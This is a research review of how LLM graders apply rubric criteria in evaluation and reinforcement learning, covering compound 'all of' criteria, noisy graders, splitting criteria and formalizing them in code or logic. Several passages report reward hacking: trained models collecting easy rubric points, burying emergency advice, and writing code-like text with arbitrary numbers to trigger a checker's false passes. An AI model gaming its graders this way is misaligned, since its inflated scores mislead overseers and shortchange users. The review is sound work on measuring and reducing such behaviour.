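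The choice between separate items and "all of" has larger consequences in training, because a model can learn to collect the easy points. Suppose a model meets each of the three parts of the 6-point item independently, and training raises its chance of meeting one part from 50% to 60%. With separate items, it gains 0.2 points on average, regardless of the other parts. Under "all of", the average gain depends on the other two parts. It is 0.49 points if the model meets each of them 90% of the time, but only 0.02 points if it meets each of them 20% of the time.

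*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with rewards that added up scores on individual criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one response, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

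The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without changing their wording, and awarded points for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The second score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shortening the responses by 42% recovered almost none of it.

This result is evidence against adding up many separate items, but it is not evidence for a strict "all of" rule. A version that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, about the same as an otherwise similar all-or-nothing version (36.8) and a single overall judgment of the whole checklist (36.7). All three scored well below the untrained model. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost. A language model also did the final scoring, with no physicians involved.

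The researchers also edited 300 responses to test what changed each reward. Padding a response by naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points when the criteria counted separately and lowered it by 0.3 when they were grouped. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by less than 1 point in both cases, and grouping did not increase that penalty.

Some evidence also favors finer criteria. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split any criterion that more than two sample responses met. Training with the resulting rubrics improved two small models, including on difficult HealthBench tasks. But the method also removed misleading and redundant criteria and adjusted the points, so the gain can't be credited to splitting alone.

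### Training on wrong verdicts

All of this assumes that the grader's verdicts are correct. In September 2026, Plesner and colleagues reported that training also tolerates considerable grading error. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with rewards from cheap graders and a few expensive ones. Grading with Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models trained with Gemma scored only 1 point lower on average than those trained with the best grader tested.

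Whether this tolerance extends to errors on compound criteria depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose the 6-point item uses "all of", and a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. A complete response earns 5.4 points on average and a partial one 0.6, so the model still has a strong incentive to complete the requirement. A second grader makes no random errors but passes every partly met "all of" criterion. It gives both responses 6 points, which removes the incentive. If few criteria are compound, the second grader could still have a lower overall error rate than the first.

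The errors in this study came from real graders rather than being added at random, and Plesner and colleagues did not analyze them by type of criterion. Some were probably tied to logical form, because one of the graders was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues had found marking criteria as met when a required part was missing. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its grader still improved from 0.33 to 0.43 on the mixed HealthBench tasks, where the best result was 0.46.

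However, no model in the study trained on rewards from the expensive reference graders. If all the training graders over-credited compound criteria, every model could have performed worse as a result, and comparing them with the best one would not reveal the loss.

Plesner and colleagues also found that graders with the same overall accuracy can produce very different results when used for training. On the hard HealthBench tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed equally well with the reference graders, with an F1 of 0.76 each. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma as the grader scored 0.34, while the one trained with Qwen3 8B scored 0.08, half its score before training. The researchers could not determine why.

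Random errors have been easier to study. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models to write code and randomly reversed some of the test results. The training method compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If the results for the whole group are reversed with probability *p*, the average push toward better responses shrinks to 1 − 2*p* of its full strength. With 20% of results reversed, the push is at 60% of full strength, and final performance was within about 1 point of training without errors, although the confidence intervals allow a larger loss. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The paper notes that these experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

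*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on arithmetic problems. Random errors and systematic false fails mostly slowed learning. Systematic false passes did lasting damage when the model could learn to trigger them. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

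A grader that passes "all of" criteria when they are only partly met could stop a model from improving, because the model could learn to supply the easy part and never the rest. The closest parallel is a checker that accepted answers close to the right number. The model trained with it soon earned the reward on nearly every attempt and stopped improving, though it didn't get worse.

Some systematic false passes don't have this effect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends more on whether a model can find and repeat an error than on how often the error occurs. In one of those studies, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete tests persistently accepted wrong programs on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that this inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't change accuracy on new problems.

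For rubrics, the best evidence again comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader on medical questions, the trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When GPT-OSS-120B was the grader, the score kept improving to the end of training. About 15% to 21% of the medical criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly credited were still credited wrongly, but that share did not grow.

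The model trained with GPT-4o-mini did not seem to exploit compound criteria in particular, since partly met compound criteria made up about the same share of its wrongly credited criteria throughout training. To isolate the effect of logical form, researchers could train one model with a grader that errs at random and another with an equally accurate grader that errs only by passing partly met "all of" criteria.

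## Whether splitting criteria makes grading more accurate

Splitting a compound criterion changes how a response earns points even when every verdict is right. Many developers also expect graders to make fewer mistakes when they judge smaller pieces. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because "splitting" can refer to three practices. For example, a rubric might have the criteria "gives the dose and names a side effect" and "recommends no antibiotic".

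- With separate calls, the grader judges each of these two criteria on its own instead of both at once. Their wording stays the same.
- When a developer splits the criterion, the grader judges "gives the dose" and "names a side effect" separately, and a rule combines the two verdicts.
- When a grader splits the response, it lists the claims that the response makes and checks each one.

Evidence that one of these practices works doesn't show that the others do. For example, a grader that fails to check the part of a criterion after "and" can still miss it when the criterion is graded in a separate call. Similarly, a list of the claims in a response won't include a side effect that the response left out.

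### One criterion per call

Pan and colleagues compared separate calls with grading a whole checklist at once on part of RubricEval. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Grader | Gives reasons first | Whole checklist | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 69.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 70.4 | 82.2 |

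Separate calls added 7 to 12 points, and asking for reasons before the verdict added 7 to 9. The gain from separate calls depended on the kind of instruction. When GPT-4.1 was asked for reasons first, separate calls raised its score from 57.9% to 83.5% on multi-turn conversations, but only from 79.7% to 81.5% on instructions that came with a system prompt.

However, the design of Pan and colleagues' benchmark favors separate calls. Their panel of four models had disagreed on every item when grading the whole checklist at once, and the same panel's separate calls supplied the labels for the easy subset. GPT-4.1 was on the panel, so its separate verdicts had helped define the right answers. Qwen2.5-32B was not on the panel, so its gain of 7 or 8 points is the better guide, though that gain also applies only to disputed criteria.

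Peng and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a fifth of RuVerBench, using human labels. On research reports, putting several criteria into one call changed the accuracy of their six graders only slightly, and not always for the worse. On coding logs, all six lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. If that fifth resembles the whole benchmark, it has only about 29 unmet coding criteria, and around six extra false passes would lower a grader's accuracy by ten points. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but all six graders are unlikely to have got worse by chance.

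Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence, which in a coding log is scattered across tool calls, edits, failures and repairs. A grader with five criteria has to look for five sets of scattered evidence in one pass. Separate calls also use the most tokens on these logs. At 49,400 tokens per log, grading twelve criteria separately requires the grader to read about 590,000 tokens instead of about 50,000. Plesner and colleagues' limit of three criteria per call is a reasonable compromise.

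### When one criterion affects the verdict on another

When a grader judges several criteria together, one verdict may also influence the next. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper from Peking University and Tencent, calls this rubric interference. The researchers kept the response and one criterion fixed and changed only the other criteria in the call.

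On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of the criteria the same verdict whether it graded them alone or in a list. In 36% of the conversations, no verdict changed. This mostly follows from the 88.7% rate. If changes were independent and each conversation had ten criteria, the most the test allowed, 0.887¹⁰, or about 30%, of the conversations would have no changes. The changes thus seem to be spread over many conversations, with a few in each. Chance explains few of them, since the models repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when they ran again with a different random seed.

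Irrelevant changes to the criteria also affected scores. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific answers with scores from 0 to 4, Qwen3-14B's scores all stayed the same for only 26% of the answers when the criteria came in a different order. When the researchers added criteria from unrelated questions, Qwen3-32B's scores all stayed the same for 20% of the answers.

A changed verdict may be better, though. The table shows the percentage of the models' HealthBench verdicts that matched GPT-4.1's.

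| Grader | One criterion per call | All criteria together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.5 |

The two smaller models gave grades closer to GPT-4.1's when they saw all the criteria together. The test set has only about 50 conversations, and GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so these differences are weak evidence for or against splitting. The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can supply useful context. For example, a criterion about the correct dose of a particular drug could show the grader which drug a vaguer criterion refers to.

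They also trained models to reason about each criterion in a list as if grading it in a separate call. After this training, Qwen3-8B gave 59% of ResearchQA answers the same scores whether it graded the criteria together or separately, up from 22%. On HealthBench, however, its verdicts on full lists matched GPT-4.1's 73.1% of the time, down from 77.3% before training, so the training apparently didn't make it more accurate.

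### Splitting the response or the standard

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of what to split. The grader received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The reference answer resembles a rubric because it sets out what a complete answer contains.

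Zhang wrote similarly detailed prompts for several ways of grading a candidate answer against a reference in one call. The grader could split the candidate into claims and look for each in the reference, split the reference into claims and look for each in the candidate, or judge the whole answer without splitting it. The table shows percent accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers. Half of the candidates were copies of the reference, and the rest gave only half of the right answers.

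| Grader | Splits the candidate | Splits nothing | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |

Splitting the candidate answer was worse than not splitting. An incomplete answer can contain only true claims, so a grader that checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, but 87% when it split the reference, which gave it a list of what to look for. Splitting both was more expensive and less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

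Only the whole-answer prompt mentioned completeness, which could have explained the difference between it and the candidate-splitting prompt. Zhang therefore tested a version of the candidate-splitting prompt that explicitly asked for completeness. On 50 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with it, compared with 88% to 94% with three whole-answer prompts.

The order changed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradict the reference. A false claim is easier to catch when the grader has to check every claim. All four graders that Zhang tried were at least as accurate when they split the candidate answer as when they split nothing. Gemini Flash Lite, for instance, scored 96.3% when it split the candidate answer and 93.0% when it split nothing.

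Splitting the reference has a large advantage on ASQA only under a strict definition of "supported". Zhang relabeled 60 of the cases and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as supported because they answered the question correctly. With these labels, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 54 cases when it split the candidate, 52 when it split nothing and 50 when it split the reference. Differences of two cases, based on one person's labels, aren't enough to establish a new ranking, but they show that a grader with a list of required parts will enforce all of them, including ones that Zhang would have excused.

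These results suggest that a grader should be given a list of the separate things it has to check. For "Gives the dose and names a side effect", that is a list of the criterion's two parts. For "Every claim has a source", the grader needs a list of the claims in the response. Splitting the second criterion would not help, because it has only one requirement, which applies to each claim.

Merely showing a grader the parts of a criterion does little to improve grading. Han and Kim presented rating guidelines for news summaries as lists of sub-criteria but still asked for one overall score. Agreement among their five graders fell from 0.577 to 0.556, and correlation with expert ratings fell from 0.501 to 0.480, though the drop in correlation could be chance. For dialogue ratings, the list made almost no difference. Listing subclaims first also did not make the model that Liu and colleagues tested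 more discerning.

None of these studies both split compound rubric criteria and compared the recombined verdicts with human verdicts on the original criteria. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria but measured scores rather than accuracy.

### When splitting a claim helps

Fact-checkers face a similar problem when they check a claim that asserts several things against evidence, much as a grader checks an "and" criterion against a response. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied 399 rumors that had spread on Twitter during breaking news. GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 subclaims, and annotators labeled each subclaim and marked the sentences that settled it. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumor was true or false. The table gives the model's macro F1.

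| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with Qwen3-14B's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Subclaims with Qwen3-14B's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

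Splitting clearly helped only when people had both matched the evidence to each subclaim and supplied the correct labels. A rubric grader normally has neither, so it judges each part against the whole response and may judge some parts wrongly. This setup is closest to the last row of the table, which has by far the lowest score. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking dataset, splitting claims without matched evidence or labels lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

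This may be too pessimistic for rubrics. Akhter and colleagues had a language model combine the labels for the parts, and did not try a fixed rule such as "true only if every part is true". The model reached only 0.627 even with the correct labels, so either it combined them badly or the truth of a rumor did not simply follow from its parts. The parts of a well-written "and" criterion do determine the verdict, and a program can combine them without error.

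Akhter and colleagues also compared Qwen3-14B with a small trained classifier that answered "unverified" for 35% of the subclaims, against 16% for Qwen. The classifier was less accurate on subclaims (0.458 against 0.569) but nearly as accurate on whole claims when each subclaim had its own evidence (0.584 against 0.596). They conclude that abstaining on a subclaim causes less error in the verdict on the whole claim than labeling the subclaim wrongly. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the classifier's result had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs.

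The number of pieces matters too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of splitting sentences from biographies written by ChatGPT. A sentence counted as supported only if a checking model found support for every subclaim. When Llama-3.1-8B did the splitting, balanced accuracy was 72.6% with a prompt that produced about 11 subclaims per sentence and 82.3% with one that produced about three. The prompts also differed in what they counted as a claim, but very fine splitting would be expected to lower accuracy, because each extra subclaim gives the checking model another chance to reject a supported sentence by mistake.

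### Recombining the verdicts

Suppose a grader passes a met part 95% of the time and an unmet part 10% of the time, independently. A criterion that requires all of five parts then passes with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

if the response meets all five, and with probability

0.95⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 0.08

if it misses one. Splitting has made false passes rare, but nearly a quarter of the complete responses now fail. With 11 parts, 43% of them would fail.

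Whether splitting improves accuracy depends on how well the grader judges the whole criterion at once. If complete responses and responses that miss one part are equally common, the split version is right 85% of the time. A grader that judged the whole criterion at once and passed 95% of complete responses would be equally accurate if it passed 26% of the responses with a missing part. Splitting therefore improves accuracy when the grader often skips parts, but can reduce it when the grader seldom does.

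An "any of" criterion has the opposite problem. If the response meets none of the five parts, the chance that the grader wrongly passes at least one is 1 − 0.90⁵, or 41%.

A grader's errors on different parts of a criterion are seldom independent. Its strictness may vary from one response to another but stay the same for every part of a given response. In that case, whenever the grader is lenient enough to pass an unmet part, it also passes all the met ones, so the chance that every part passes equals the chance that the hardest part passes.

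| The response meets | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 77% | 95% |
| Four parts | 8% | 10% |
| Three parts | 0.9% | 10% |

Shared errors remove most of the false fails that splitting causes, but also much of its protection against false passes when several parts are missing. Grading the parts in separate calls does not make the errors independent, because the same model may misread the same passage each time.

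Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how often a grader wrongly accepts or rejects single elements, using short science answers and ten-part checklists. Zhu chose which of the ten elements to include in each answer, so the right verdicts were known, and replaced most of the missing ones with a similar sentence that made a different point. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. False fails hardly accumulate for a grader this lenient. At these rates, if errors are independent, a five-part "all of" criterion would pass 99.5% of complete responses and about 10% of those missing one part.

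The errors were not independent. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines could have prevented many of them. Errors also clustered within individual answers, and this clustering changes the arithmetic for a single criterion.

When a criterion sets a threshold, a single wrong verdict on an element can change the result for an answer near that threshold. In Zhu's figures, Haiku was right on 95.3% of the individual elements. Its recombined verdict would have been right for 90.0% of the answers if the criterion had been "at least six of the ten", and for 96.1% if it had been "at least four of the ten".

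Some developers average the verdicts on the parts instead of requiring the response to pass all of them. The average measures how much of the criterion the response meets, which may be fine for partial credit but doesn't show whether the response meets every part. With the original error rates, a response that misses one of five parts has an expected average of 0.78, compared with 0.95 for a complete one. If the pass mark were 80%, the incomplete response would pass 83% of the time.

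To train the model that splits claims, Magomere and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the subclaims were supported. This is a compromise between the ordinary mean, which one low value lowers less, and the product, which it lowers more. With four subclaims at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the ordinary mean is 0.78, the geometric mean is 0.61 and the product is 0.08. Only the product estimates the chance that all five subclaims are true, and only if they are independent.

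How the verdicts are combined matters less for comparing two responses. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and combined the verdicts in four ways, with different weights and with or without intermediate headings. How often the total favored the response people preferred changed by less than 2 percentage points.

A grader that can answer "cannot assess" also needs a rule for combining that answer with its other verdicts. If any required part is unmet, the whole criterion is unmet, even if other parts can't be assessed. If one part can't be assessed and the rest are met, the whole criterion can't be assessed. An average that leaves out the missing verdict would give the response full marks in the second case.

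### What splitting can lose

All of this assumes that the parts together mean the same as the original. The table shows four ways in which they may not.

| Original criterion | Careless split | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a trial that was randomized and enrolled children | Cites a randomized trial. Cites a trial that enrolled children. | A response citing a different trial for each part passes both but fails the original |
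| Explains the risks before recommending surgery | Explains the risks. Recommends surgery. | A response that gives the risks last passes both but fails the original |
| Does not recommend both ibuprofen and aspirin | Does not recommend ibuprofen. Does not recommend aspirin. | A response that recommends only ibuprofen meets the original but fails one part |
| If the user is pregnant and has a fever, advises seeing a doctor today | If the user is pregnant, advises this. If the user has a fever, advises this. | A response without the advice to a feverish user who isn't pregnant meets the original but fails one part |

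The first row concerns a link between the parts, since one trial has to satisfy both. In symbols,

∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)) entails ∃x A(x) ∧ ∃x B(x),

but the reverse does not hold. "The same source supports both figures" has the same problem. A universal requirement is safe to split in this way, because "every citation has a date and an author" means exactly that every citation has a date and every citation has an author.

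In the third row, the "not" applies to the whole pair, so a program would have to combine the two verdicts with "or". If the author had written "recommends neither ibuprofen nor aspirin", the split in the table would be correct.

Splitting a conditional criterion can make grading inconsistent even when the split is logically valid. "If the user mentions chest pain, advises emergency care and warns against driving" splits into two conditionals with the same condition. If the grader checks them in separate calls, it may count a tight chest as chest pain in one call but not in the other. A developer can avoid this by having the grader judge the condition once and use that verdict for both parts.

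An author can often repair a split criterion by adding a part that states the missing relationship between the other parts, such as "the risks come before the recommendation". But for the trial in the first row, that added part would be "the same trial was randomized and enrolled children", which is the original criterion again, so it is better not to split it.

Magomere and colleagues tried to preserve such links in fact-checking. They prompted a model to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, then identify relations such as cause, time, comparison and negation, and only then split it. The prompt alone did not improve results, with a macro F1 of about 69.2% over six tests, compared with 69.8% for an existing prompt without these steps. After training, which also rewarded the model when its subclaims led to correct verdicts, the score rose to 71.8%. They did not separately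 test the effect of identifying relations.

A part can also become harder to interpret when the grader no longer sees what it belongs to. Qian and colleagues tested this with criteria from HealthBench and RubricBench, which they grouped under headings. They edited correct responses to break chosen criteria, then asked models to find the broken ones. An answer counted as right only if it named all the broken criteria and no others. The table gives the percentage of right answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

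| Criteria broken | Criterion alone | Headings checked first | Criterion with its headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26.8 | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| Several under one heading | 11.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Several under different headings | 23.9 | 16.4 | 28.2 |

The figures are low because an answer counts as correctly graded only if every verdict in the rubric is right. An edit may also have broken a criterion that Qian and colleagues did not mean to break, and a model that noticed would be marked wrong.

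Showing the headings next to each criterion helped in all three cases, by 1 to 3 points for Llama 3.1 405B. Checking the headings first usually made results worse. In that version, the model looked at individual criteria only under headings where it suspected a fault, so if it overlooked a fault at the heading, it never checked the criteria below. To save money, a developer might similarly judge a compound criterion whole and split it only when the grader sees a problem, but this would miss the false passes that splitting is supposed to catch.

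### Clarifying a criterion instead

Splitting a criterion does not remove ambiguity. If "names the main side effects" has two readings, it still has both after a developer separates it from "gives the dose". The developer can rewrite the unclear part instead, but without human verdicts it is hard to know whether the new wording is right.

Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the sub-criteria that their graders disagreed on most. On news summaries, the graders then agreed more with each other but no more with experts. As a control, the model also rewrote an equal number of sub-criteria chosen at random from the rest. Rewriting the disputed sub-criteria raised agreement among the graders by 0.090 over the unedited list, compared with 0.016 for the randomly chosen ones. Disagreement was therefore a way to find wording that the graders read differently.

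Nevertheless, the graders matched the experts slightly better after the random rewriting (a correlation of 0.516) than after the targeted rewriting (0.494), though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. On HealthBench, where the method changed only five of 34 kinds of criteria, agreement among the graders hardly changed. Macro F1 against the physicians' majority verdicts fell from 0.681 to 0.659, which may also be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among graders to find unclear wording, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what it should mean.

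When a criterion is split, every grader may agree on the parts and still be wrong about the original, if the split dropped a link between the parts that the original required. To detect this, a developer needs people to grade a sample of responses against the original criterion. The sample needs to include some responses that meet all but one part and some that meet every part but lack the link.

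## Translating criteria into code or logic

A developer can have a program handle the logic of a criterion ("and", "every", "not", "if" and counting) and have a language model answer only the questions that require reading, such as whether a report labels a particular work as a preprint. Translating a criterion into code or a logical formula for this purpose is called formalization. The program applies every part of the translated criterion, including each "not", but its verdict can still be wrong if the translation or one of the model's answers is wrong.

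### The preprint criterion as a program

The criterion "If the report cites preprints, it labels every one of them as such and describes none as peer-reviewed" shrank earlier to ∀x ( P(x) → [ L(x) ∧ ¬R(x) ] ). Applying it takes three steps:

1. List the works that the report cites.
2. For each work, decide whether it is a preprint (P), whether the report labels it as one (L) and whether the report describes it as peer-reviewed (R).
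3. Combine the answers.

In the programming language Python, the last step is one line:

```
met = all(not P[x] or (L[x] and not R[x]) for x in citations)
```

The second step needs a model for L and R, because a report can label a preprint in many ways. It may also need a database lookup for P.

Suppose an invented Report D cites four works:

| Work | Preprint? | Labeled as one? | Described as peer-reviewed? | Passes? |
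|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Work 4 breaks the rule, so the correct verdict is "not met". One mistake at any step is enough to reverse it:

| Step | Mistake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| List | Work 4 appears only in a figure caption, and the list omits it | Met |
| Decide | The model takes work 4 for a journal article | Met |
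| Combine | The program has `any` in place of `all` | Met |

A wrong formula can also fail a report that meets the criterion. If the formula bans "peer-reviewed" for all citations instead of only for preprints, work 1 violates it, and Report D will fail even after its author labels work 4.

Leaving a cited work off the list can make a report wrongly pass an "every" criterion, but can't make it wrongly fail. If the software finds each citation 95% of the time, a report whose only violation is one unlabeled preprint will pass at least 5% of the time, even if the model judges every listed work correctly. An omission can only cause a false fail when the criterion is "at least one", but can cause either error when it is "exactly five".

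The worst case is an empty list of citations. Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list, as logic requires, so if the software can't read a file, the report passes with no citations checked. A simple safeguard is to compare the length of the list with an independent count, such as the last number in the bibliography, and return "cannot assess" if they differ.

### Code for counting, a model for reading

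Programs have long checked simple formatting rules. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of instruction following, used a fixed set of requirements, such as a minimum number of words, and a program to check each one. This approach can't grade a requirement unless someone has already written a program for it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the checks as needed. The model translates an instruction into a formula, then writes a Python program for each requirement that code can check and a short question to a model for each one that needs reading. Z3, a logic solver, computes the final verdict from the results.

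They tested this on 820 texts, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. All the methods below used GPT-4.1.

| Method | False passes (of 429) | False fails (of 391) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grader | 347 | 2 | 57% |
| Step-by-step grader with an optimized prompt | 41 | 173 | 74% |
| Three grader roles that debate | 117 | 60 | 78% |
| Solver, with a model judging every requirement | 81 | 49 | 84% |
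| Solver, with code where possible | 23 | 18 | 95% |

The optimized prompt mostly replaced false passes with false fails. The solver made fewer errors of both kinds than the debate, although asking about each requirement separately may explain part of that gain. Adding code removed more than two thirds of the remaining errors, largely because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

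This benchmark suits code unusually well because every instruction contains at least one requirement that code can check, and only the requirements about topic and tone need reading. The gain also depended on the model. The F1 score rose from 69.1% to 94.8% with GPT-4.1 and from 76.9% to 83.9% with DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 66.6% to 37.3% with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini put requirements into the wrong group in 508 of the 820 instructions, and then, for example, tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

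All 23 of GPT-4.1's false passes occurred because the model altered the text while copying it into the checking program, and the altered text met the requirements. Reading the original file directly would presumably have prevented this. Of the 18 false fails, 12 came from wrong judgments on requirements that had to be checked by reading the text, and only one came from misreading the instruction.

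### Rubrics with no model at grading time

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) went further by removing the model from grading. Three models each translated general criteria, such as cogency, into Python scoring functions, in three versions that used different text-analysis tools. These programs then chose the better of two responses. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give about 50%.

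| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B applies the written criteria | 52 | 76 | 62 |
| Best of nine generated programs | 53 | 91 | 75 |
| Worst of nine generated programs | 40 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 chooses without criteria | 64 | 90 | 79 |

The best programs did well on arguments and general help, but a developer would need labeled examples to know which of the nine to use. On HealthBench, neither the programs nor Qwen did much better than chance. The fastest set of programs took about 0.009 seconds per response, compared with 1.7 seconds for Qwen.

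Code can also contain ordinary bugs. One generated function declared a maximum of 20 points, but its parts added up to 19. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to satisfy the checks without giving better answers. For instance, a program that searches for "see a doctor" would also credit "there is no need to see a doctor".

### A correct formula over wrong judgments

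A solver can combine a model's answers even when none of the requirements is suitable for code. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, used a moderation policy as an example. A message counts as disruptive if it addresses a group (C₁), targets that group for a trait such as ethnicity (C₂), and involves bias (C₃), violence (C₄) or genocide (C₅):

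C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

In their system, Logitext, a model judges the five clauses and the solver evaluates the formula. GPT-4o was more accurate with Logitext than with an ordinary prompt on seven of ten classification tasks. But its average accuracy was slightly lower with Logitext, at 59% against 61% on the five legal tasks and 64% against 68% on the other five, because the losses were larger than the gains. On one task about supply-chain disclosures, accuracy fell from 72% to 33%.

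Oh and colleagues trace the failures mainly to wrong judgments on single clauses. A model that read the whole document sometimes reached the right verdict anyway, but the solver had to take each clause verdict as given. In some annotations, a list of examples had also become a list of requirements joined by "and". The phrase "the main risks (bleeding, infection, scarring)" has the same ambiguity.

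Whether a wrong verdict on one clause changes the final result depends on the formula. GPT-4.1-nano misjudged at least one clause of the moderation policy for most messages. If it wrongly finds violence in a message that expresses bias, the "or" is still true, but the same mistake can reverse the result if the message expresses neither bias nor genocide. The errors were mostly the same in all 100 runs, so voting would not have removed them, though rewording a clause might.

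Oh and colleagues also compared models that did the logic themselves with models that left it to a solver. The solver helped small models most, and it helped less as models got stronger. A frontier grader may therefore gain little from giving a solver a short "and" or "or", but it may still gain a lot from giving it a count.

### Rewards that follow an instruction's structure

Formalization can also shape the reward that a model receives in training. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, represent an instruction as a tree of requirements and score each kind of branch differently:

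- Requirements joined by "and" receive the average of their scores.
- In a sequence, each failed step multiplies the credit for every later step by a factor λ between 0 and 1.
- In an "if … else", only the branch that applies counts.

If a response fails the first of three ordered steps and completes the other two, a plain average gives it 0.67. With λ = 0.5, the reward is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.33.

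After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.5. Without the structured rewards, it rose to 67.6, so the structure seems to account for about 4 points of the gain. These scores measure how well the trained model follows instructions, not how accurately its responses were graded.

The "and" rule gives partial credit, so it is not a logical "and". The "if" rule follows the convention of dropping a requirement when its condition is not met. GPT-4.1 checks the condition using only the user's input, which works for "if the user mentions chest pain" but not for "if the report cites preprints", which depends on the report.

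### Checking what an agent did

Logs of agents' actions are easier to formalize than prose, because the software has already recorded each action with its name, inputs and result. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) check such logs with temporal logic, which adds operators for time. With G for "at every point" and F for "now or at some later point", the rule that every search must lead to a citation is:

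G(search → F cite)

People write these rules directly in terms of the recorded actions, so no model has to translate them from English. The rules can reveal failures that checking only the final answer would miss. In a benchmark of arithmetic procedures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its steps.

Elkoussy and Perez also compared a formula with a model grader on 1,917 logs of agents answering questions about software. The formula required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. The model grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the log supported every factual claim. The formula accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model accepted 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6%, but two graders with those acceptance rates would agree on about 75% by chance.

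Elkoussy and Perez infer that the model treated the formula's condition as necessary but not sufficient. That doesn't fit their percentages, which imply that around 60% of the answers the model accepted had failed the formula. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the model or the formula was right more often.

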